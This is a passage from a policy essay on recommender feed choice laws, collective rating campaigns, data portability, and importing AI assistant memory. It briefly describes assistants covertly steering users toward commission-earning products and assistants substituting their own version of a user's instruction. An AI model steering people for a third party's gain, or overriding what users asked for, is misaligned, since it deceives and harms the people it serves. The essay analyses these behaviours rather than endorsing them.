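Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If there are several options, platforms must let users choose between them at any time, from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling roughly means using personal data to predict what someone likes.

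A non-personalised feed need not be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular where the user lives and elsewhere, so it still favours whatever gets the most engagement from other people.

A right to a non-profiled feed is of little use if the app keeps undoing the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram made their non-profiled feeds hard to find and returned users to the personalised feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach for Dutch users and to keep it in place after they closed the app or moved to another section. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. The ruling was provisional because it came in summary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

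The French business site Journal de l'Économie reports that the EU option remains hard to find and that few people turn it on, although it gives no figures. If this is right, low use in Europe is weak evidence that people are content, because many have not had a convenient choice.

In September 2026, while the Digital Duty of Care law was still a draft, Australia's Prime Minister announced in *My feed, My Way* that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one showing the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the law on 25 November. It lets people opt out of personalised recommendations in their default feeds, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*.

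The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) allowed the minister to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let users manage how features such as recommendations work for them. This provision was meant to create the feed choice but did not mention it explicitly. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, noted that the tools were still unspecified while the government and the press were already describing an off switch. The final law also makes such tools mandatory, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports, so the prompt's wording and timing may depend on later rules.

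Australia's digital duty of care law takes effect 12 months after royal assent, according to Punto Informatico's *Ban per algoritmi e chatbot AI in Australia con multe pesanti*, which means towards the end of 2027. The draft capped the civil penalty for a breach at 60,000 penalty units, and the government said a breach could cost up to A$109.2 million. Parliament raised the cap to 5% of a company's global turnover where that is greater, and gave users a right to sue. The opposition leader has said he would try to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *Avustralya'da Dijital Bakım Yükümlülüğü tasarısı 97 oyla parlamentodan geçti*.

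The government called its approach a "neutral choice", neither opt-in nor opt-out. Whether it is neutral depends on details such as what happens when someone closes the prompt without answering. If they stay on the personalised feed, that feed is still the default. In FBC News' *Choice, not censorship*, Caitlin McGrane, a social media researcher at RMIT University, compared the prompt to cookie notices, which she said create an "illusion of control". The comparison is fair up to a point, but people dismiss cookie notices partly because they see them on nearly every website, whereas they use only a few social networks. Answering the prompt also has an effect they can see.

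A feed of followed accounts suits some apps better than others. Someone who follows 200 friends on Facebook has plenty to read, but many TikTok users follow few people and rely on recommendations to find anything. If they try the new feed and switch back the same day, that is better evidence of how TikTok works than of whether they like its algorithm.

Users also can't easily check that a platform has honoured their choice, a problem Catherine Page Jeffery of the University of Sydney raises in ABC Color's *Desconectar el algoritmo* (2026). Australia's law partly addresses this by letting regulators investigate platforms through anonymous "sock puppet" accounts (*Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). An official could open two accounts that follow the same people, turn recommendations off in both and then use them very differently. If the feeds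 differed, the platform would still be personalising them. DIGI, which represents internet companies, objects that the regulator's powers to use fake accounts and obtain information about people's use of services raise serious privacy issues.

### Changing other people's recommendations

All these controls act on one person's feed, but a recommender also uses each person's behaviour to predict what others will like, so users can influence the ranking together. For example, readers on TikTok have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors, which they believed the algorithm was suppressing. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to affect what other people saw.

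Their game-theoretic model explains when this can work. A platform has an incomplete table of how much each user likes each item. It fills the gaps using the strongest patterns in the table and discards the weaker ones. A small group with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, so the platform may discard the information it needs to serve them.

Suppose nine readers rate a popular novel 4 and a poetry book 0, while a tenth rates the novel 0 and the poetry 5. In this example, the strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 12 for the novel's fans and 5 for the poetry reader. If the system keeps only patterns stronger than 6, it discards the poetry reader's pattern and shows her the novel.

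Now four of the novel's fans pretend to like the poetry book too.

| Rating the four give the poetry | Strength of the weaker pattern | Poetry reader gets | The four get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 5.0 | Novel | Novel |
| 2 | 5.6 | Novel | Novel |
| 3 | 6.2 | Poetry | Novel |
| 5 | 7.3 | Poetry | Poetry |

A rating of 2 is too low to help. At 3, the poetry reader gets the right book and nobody else's recommendation gets worse. At 5, the system wrongly classifies the four as poetry lovers. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a range of ratings high enough to help but low enough to avoid this error. They also provide a method for finding a suitable rating, which requires the group to share information and coordinate.

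In the model, the campaign also benefits the platform, even though it may look like a protest. Total ratings in the example rise from 41 to 53 when the four readers each give the poetry a 3. A company that measured engagement would record a gain of 12, none of which reflects what those four readers enjoy. The poetry reader does get a better recommendation, but the total doesn't include that improvement.

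The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, first on real reading records and then on altered ones. In the altered records, 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books and some earlier books by the niche authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers the campaign was meant to help, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

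The simulation is better evidence that the mechanism works than that an ordinary campaign would succeed, because few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Participants also have to care at least a little about the people they are helping, since their own recommendations don't improve. People with worse motives can use the same mechanism, and Fedorova and colleagues point out that their model also applies to bots and coordinated negative reviews. A platform that makes its ranking harder for bots to influence may also make it harder for readers to influence.

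## Does taking one's data to another provider give users control?

A company decides which settings its users get, but users who can leave have some influence over the company whatever the settings are. How much influence they have depends on their switching costs, meaning the money, time, data or contacts they would lose by changing provider. Two reforms are meant to lower these costs. Data portability lets users obtain their data in usable form and move them to another provider. Interoperability lets separate services work together continuously, so users who leave one can still reach the people on it.

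### When it pays to leave

A user gains by switching when:

value of the rival − value of the current provider > switching cost

Suppose two assistants would each be worth £120 to a user over the next year. Switching would cost her £60, mostly in time spent telling the new one about her family, diet and work. Her current provider can then make its service up to £60 a year worse before she has a reason to leave.

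In the earlier kettle example, an assistant that recommended the more expensive kettle to earn a commission left its user £9 worse off. With a switching cost of £60, the provider could do this six times a year without giving her a reason to leave. If an import tool cut the switching cost to £15, the provider could do it only once a year.

Being able to move her data gives a user control only if she notices that her assistant is steering her. Most participants in the e-book experiment could not tell which books the assistant was promoting, and a user who believes the advice is good won't leave because of it. The rival must also behave better. If both assistants favour the expensive kettle, she has no reason to switch, however easy it is.

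Easier switching can also lead to worse offers for new users. A company that expects to keep its users for years has a reason to attract them with a good deal, and it may offer less if they can easily leave. Economic theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether easier switching benefits users overall.

### Friends who stay behind

Much of what users lose by leaving a social network is contact with other people. A California State Assembly analysis of an interoperability bill notes that a Gmail user can email an Outlook user, but a Facebook user can't reach an X user in this way.

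Suppose a rival network's feed is worth £40 a year more to a user than her current one. She has 50 friends on the current network, and contact with each is worth £2 a year to her. Moving her photographs and posts by hand would take time she values at £30, or £5 with a good export tool. If users of the two networks could contact each other, she would keep nine-tenths of the value of her contacts after switching.

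| | Cost of moving her data | Value of contacts lost | Total switching cost | With a rival worth £40 more, she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No portability | £30 | £100 | £130 | Stays |
| Portability only | £5 | £100 | £105 | Stays |
| Portability and interoperability | £5 | £10 | £15 | Leaves |

Portability alone still helps if friends move one after another, because each friend who leaves gives the others a reason to follow. With portability, she would move once 17 of her 50 friends had gone, instead of 23. But those 17 face much the same calculation, and the first to move would have no friends to follow.

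An assistant is different, because its usefulness to one person depends little on whether her friends use it. In *The Memory Wars*, Mario Brcic (2025) nevertheless calls assistant memory "Network Effect 2.0". He argues that an assistant's value rises more than proportionally as it learns about its user, until leaving feels like a "cognitive amputation". That would be a large switching cost, but not a network effect in the usual sense, since no one else has to move. Portability could in principle remove most of this switching cost.

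Brcic's claim about value is also doubtful. A user who has mentioned her nut allergy, her job and her children has probably supplied the most useful facts, and her thousandth conversation may add little. Brcic offers no measurements and lists switching costs among the things researchers still need to measure, for example by timing how long a new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one.

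### Which data European law covers

A provider may hold three kinds of data about a user:

- Provided data are what she entered, such as posts, prompts, ratings and uploaded files.
- Observed data are what the company recorded her doing, such as searches, clicks and watch time.
- Inferences are what the company worked out from the rest, such as a predicted interest in true crime, or the weights a model learned from her behaviour.

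A rival recommender would benefit most from the observed data, because it could train its own model on them. Some inferences would be useless to it. For example, X's retrieval model represents a user as a list of numbers that has meaning only alongside the numbers it gives to posts. But an inference in words, such as "likes cookery videos", would be easy to move.

*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main European laws. The table combines its account with the wording of the laws and regulators' guidance.

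| Law | Whom it binds | Provided data | Observed data | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Organisations that process personal data automatically, based on consent or a contract | Yes | Yes, according to regulators | No |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Data Act | Holders of data from connected devices and related services | Only if tied to the device or service | Yes | No |

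Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to receive data they have "provided" in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and to send it to another provider. European data protection authorities said in 2017 guidance that "provided" data includes observed data such as search history, but not inferences. Fenwick and colleagues read the GDPR's related right of access more narrowly, as excluding observed data.

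Article 20 also requires companies to transfer data directly to each other where this is technically feasible, but it doesn't oblige them to make their systems compatible. In practice, a user often gets a file in JSON, a format that most people other than programmers can't easily use. Fenwick and colleagues call the result "Portability Impossibility".

The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring gatekeepers to provide free tools that give users, and third parties they authorise, continuous and real-time access to data that users provide or generate through their activity. A rival could therefore keep receiving a user's new viewing history instead of relying on a file from last month. A gatekeeper that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which can include virtual assistants.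 A separate article requires designated messaging services, but not social media feeds, to interoperate with rivals on request.

The Data Act covers connected products such as thermostats, cars and watches, whether or not the company holding the data is dominant. A household could use it to send its heating data to a rival energy adviser. The Act covers virtual assistants only when they interact with such products, so it does little for someone who wants to move years of conversations about her career to another provider.

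### Utah's law and proposals for AI assistants

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, made Utah the first American state to require interoperability between social media platforms. When a user asks for a copy of her data, a platform must include her "social graph", which covers her connections, posts and reactions to others' posts. The platform must also run an interface that lets her share data with other social media services and lets third parties see her posts and receive notice of new ones.

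This interface has to use an open protocol, a public technical standard free of licence fees and patent restrictions. Companies don't have to share their ranking systems or their inferences about a user, and the social graph leaves out other people's private messages. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, but the agency responsible has to enforce the law within its existing budget.

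An amended version will replace much of this on 1 July 2027. Platforms will have to supply a copy within five business days, and users will be able to choose to share only part of their data. Platforms will need a person's consent before sharing their data as part of a friend's social graph. The new text also makes explicit that no company has to accept incoming data.

That last rule limits what leaving can achieve. If a user moves from Facebook to a smaller network, she may be able to read posts from friends who consent, but Facebook does not have to show her posts to them. In the example above, suppose half the value of each contact comes from reading a friend's posts and half from the friend reading hers. Even if she keeps all of the first half, she loses £50 in contacts and £5 in moving her data, which is more than the rival's £40 advantage.

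In February 2026, California lawmaker Josh Lowenthal planned a bill modelled on Utah's law (Oxford, 2026, *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data*).

Utah's definition of social media covers services whose content comes mainly from account holders, so it excludes an ordinary AI assistant. The Kentucky General Assembly's bill *AN ACT relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026) would cover both social media and AI assistants. It defines "contextual data" as what a user gives an AI system and the context of her interactions with it, including prompts, conversation histories, files and preferences. The company running the assistant would have to export these data, delete them on request, and provide an interface through which other assistants could receive them and be notified of updates.

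The bill, *House Bill 559* (2026), doesn't settle whether a preference the assistant inferred counts as contextual data. It exempts inferences held by social media companies but not those held by AI companies. However, it lets AI companies withhold trade secrets, and a company could argue that its profile of a user is one. The legislature's last recorded action on the bill was to send it to a House committee on 11 February.

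A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 9 July, takes a narrower approach. Chatbot providers that keep a user's chat log would have to store it in a portable, downloadable form that people and machines can read. They could not sell the log and, in most cases, could not keep it for more than five years. The log would include a user's message mentioning her nut allergy, but perhaps not the assistant's own notes about her.

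### Moving an assistant's memory

Some AI companies have built import tools without waiting for such laws, because making it easy to switch to their service helps them attract rivals' users. Anthropic added one to Claude in 2026, and Google followed for Gemini in March. In Google's announcement, *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) wrote, "Starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel daunting".

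Both tools can move a summary of what the old assistant remembers:

1. The user copies a ready-made prompt from Claude or Gemini.
2. She pastes it into her old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows about her.
3. She pastes the summary into the new assistant's import box.
4. The new assistant saves the details for later conversations.

According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, Claude can take up to 24 hours to absorb the summary. The user can then review its saved memories in her settings.

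Gemini can also import whole conversations. The user requests an export from ChatGPT or Claude, waits for the file, and uploads it to Gemini. Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives a limit of 5 GB per file and five files a day. The user can then search and continue the imported chats. If the upload is interrupted, only some chats may be imported, and Google advises deleting the import and trying again.

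Google's tools for importing data into Gemini don't work with business, school or supervised accounts, or for people under 18. At launch, they were also unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Europeans therefore had a legal right to take their data out of ChatGPT but couldn't use Google's tools to bring it into Gemini. Article 20 of the GDPR gives users the right to send their data to another company, but it doesn't guarantee them a tool that can use it.

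The pasted summary has an advantage over the legal right to a copy because it may include the old assistant's inferences about a user, such as a preference for short answers or worries about money. Article 20 doesn't cover these inferences. But the assistant selects what to include. Engadget advises ChatGPT users to choose the slower "Thinking" mode for a more thorough summary, which implies that the quick version leaves things out. The old provider also has little commercial reason to make its assistant good at this task.

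An omission or error in the summary can affect advice long after the move. Suppose a user asked her old assistant for vegetarian recipes because her mother was visiting, and the summary records her as vegetarian. If she asks her new assistant where to eat in a town with 200 restaurants, ten of them vegetarian, the error could remove the other 190 before she sees any suggestions. Ten good suggestions would give her no reason to suspect it. The original conversation would have made clear that her mother was the vegetarian, but the summary doesn't include that conversation.

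A missing fact can do more harm. If the summary leaves out her nut allergy, the new assistant may recommend a dish that makes her ill. She might also be less careful than someone starting afresh, because she thinks the assistant already has this information.

Uploading the full history reduces the risk of omissions but carries over more outdated information. Someone who trained for a marathon last year and has since injured her knee may keep getting running plans. Yang's experiment on assistants that substitute their own version of an instruction shows how easily a user can accept a result based on what she used to want.

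The user is probably safest writing the summary herself, or at least correcting it before pasting it in. A page about her allergies, family, work and preferred style of answer would cover most of what an assistant needs. She could also include how she wants to change, such as by cooking more, which her old conversations might not show.

### What earlier portability rules achieved

Wong and Henderson (2019) tested Article 20 for *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* by sending 230 portability requests to a wide range of organisations. The replies came in many file formats, some of which did not meet the law's requirements, and some organisations confused portability with other data rights.

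Syrmoudis and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability Between Online Services*, examined data export and import at 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany. The larger services exported more kinds of data than the smaller ones and offered more ways to import data.

Large companies have the most users to lose, but Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest that they could safely be generous with exports while no infrastructure for direct transfers existed. An export is little threat to a company if no rival can use it. The finding also means that import tools may mainly help large companies take users from small ones.

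Portability worked better for mobile phone numbers. Many countries let customers keep their number when they changed network, which removed a major obstacle to switching. In *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, Sean Lyons (2006) compared countries and found that the policy lowered prices and led more customers to switch where transfers took no more than a few days, but not where they took longer. In *The Economic Impacts of Wireless Number Portability*, Minjung Park (2011) found that American prices fell after portability was introduced, and fell more on plans with many minutes than on plans with few.

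These studies support the basic mechanism, and Lyons's result suggests that small delays matter. But a phone number differs from a feed history in three ways that made number portability more likely to succeed. Every network can use a phone number without interpreting it. Customers could already call people on other networks, so they didn't have to persuade their friends to switch too. And customers can compare prices, but users can't easily compare how two rankings would affect the way they spend their evenings.

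The most useful evidence on assistants would come from an experiment. A company could randomly offer new users a summary import, a full chat history import or neither, then compare how often they had to correct the assistant and how many went back to their old one. If people who start with nothing catch up within a week, assistant memory is a weaker form of lock-in than Brcic fears. The case for laws such as Kentucky's proposal would be stronger if they are still behind after six months.

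### More copies, and other people's secrets

Letting users take their data to another provider can lead companies to collect more of it. Lam and Liu (2020) show how in a theoretical paper, *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* A user who knows she can take her data with her later has less reason to withhold it now, so she gives her current provider more. The provider can use the extra data to improve parts of its service that she can't take with her, such as its predictions. In some cases this improvement outweighs the greater ease of switching, and a new rival finds it harder to attract her.

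Moving conversations to another provider also usually copies them, so both providers then have them. Google states that it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its AI models, although users can delete these chats. The Kentucky bill addresses the duplication by pairing the right to export with a right to deletion. If a user made both requests, only one copy would remain, but deletion would not necessarily undo what a model had already learned.

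A user's data also contain information about other people. Her chats may describe her sister's illness or a colleague's divorce, and the steps Google lists for importing chats include no way for the sister or colleague to object. A friend list on social media likewise contains information about everyone on it.

Utah's amended law deals with this by requiring each friend's consent, which makes leaving harder. In the example with 50 friends, interoperability reduced the loss of contacts to £10 because it covered everyone. If only 30 friends agree, the user loses all contact with the other 20, worth £40, and a tenth of the value of the 30, worth £6. Adding £5 for moving her data brings her switching cost to £51, so she stays. At least 37 of the 50 would have to agree to make the move worthwhile. Since many people ignore such requests, the consent rule could easily stop her from switching, though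 it protects her friends' privacy.

One compromise would separate a friend's identity from the friend's posts. The new service could use scrambled identifiers to look for matching accounts and tell the user only about friends who had chosen to be found there. She would not find her other friends this way, but no company would learn anything new about people who had not agreed.

Exports create security risks as well. Someone who gets into a user's account for five minutes could request years of conversations in one file. A scammer could publish their own "memory import" prompt and ask people to paste in the result. Companies can reduce such risks with stronger identity checks, but each check makes leaving harder. Fenwick and colleagues note that strict identity checks have already made it hard for people to use agents that exercise their data rights for them.

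Fenwick and colleagues also worry about the number of links between services. If every service exchanges data directly with every other, n services need n(n − 1)/2 connections. Seven services would need 21 connections, and 80, the number they suggest an average consumer might use, would need 3,160. Each connection is another place where data can leak. The figure is a worst case, because users don't need every pair of services, such as a bank and a music app, to exchange data, but it explains why they look for a different arrangement.

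### Keeping the data oneself

Fenwick and colleagues propose that individuals hold their own data. At present, a company stores a user's data and she has a right to ask for a copy. She would instead gather the data in a secure personal space that she controls, and applications, including AI assistants, would work with it there. A company would get no data until she gave it access.

To change assistants, she would then withdraw one company's permission and give it to another. Her old assistant would no longer write the summary, and she could correct an error once instead of at every provider. The 80 services would need 80 connections to her store rather than 3,160 to each other. Brcic also recommends user-owned memory and suggests using secure hardware to keep it private from the companies that process it.

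They contrast this with two projects they class as centred on businesses. Gaia-X, started by the German and French governments, sets common standards for sharing data between organisations. The company Inrupt promotes personal data "pods". The researchers consider a data store under the individual's direct control both more desirable and more feasible than before. Two of them have a commercial interest in the subject, as one co-founded Prifina, a personal-data company, and another runs a venture capital firm.

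Under this proposal, most people would pay or trust a company to run their data store, and that company could become hard to leave. A store that combined medical, financial and social data would also be a more attractive target for thieves than any one service's records. A provider could make full access a condition of service, much as websites now ask for consent to cookies, and a tired user would probably agree.

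The store also would not automatically contain everything. TikTok's own systems record how long a person watches each video, so the law would have to make the company send her that record and restrict what the company kept. If all users withheld their histories, a recommender would also lose the comparisons between similar users that it relies on. A language model that filters content depends less on those comparisons, so the proposal suits assistants better than today's video feeds.

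### What leaving can change

Leaving is most effective against a change that users notice and rivals don't copy. If an assistant becomes more expensive, adds intrusive advertisements or starts refusing ordinary requests, easy switching gives users a quick remedy and the company a reason to avoid such changes. Easy switching also partly meets Pettit's objection to unchecked power.

Switching providers gives a user little control over the ranking objective if every large rival maximises engagement. Portability may even help the new provider maximise it. If a user leaves to escape the true-crime videos that keep her awake, and her viewing history moves with her, the new provider will know from the first evening what she finds hardest to stop watching. Utah's amended law offers a partial solution by letting users share only part of their data. She could transfer her friends list and her history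 of cookery videos without her true-crime history.

For some people, the main attraction of switching providers is leaving their data behind. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that people normally forget much of what they tell each other, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. A company's records don't fade like this. Someone recovering from a gambling problem might reasonably prefer an assistant that has no record of it, provided that the old provider also deletes its records.

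Moving to another provider doesn't undo the old algorithm's influence either. X's algorithm led users to follow certain accounts, for example, and an exported social graph would include such accounts along with a user's friends. The user could remove them only if she remembered which accounts she had chosen herself. Exit of any form also doesn't help the students who wished that nobody on campus used TikTok, because each could already leave alone but would be worse off.

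A copy of one's data can be useful even without another provider to take it to. Dorri and Zwick describe a customer who disputes a decision, such as a refused loan, while the company quotes old conversations she can no longer check. With her own copy, she could check what she and the assistant had said. She could also give the copy to a researcher or regulator, who could compare it with other people's and look for steering that none of the users had noticed. Dorri and Zwick expect enforceable rights to portability and erasure to reduce the harm from one-sided records, but they present this as a proposition for others to test.
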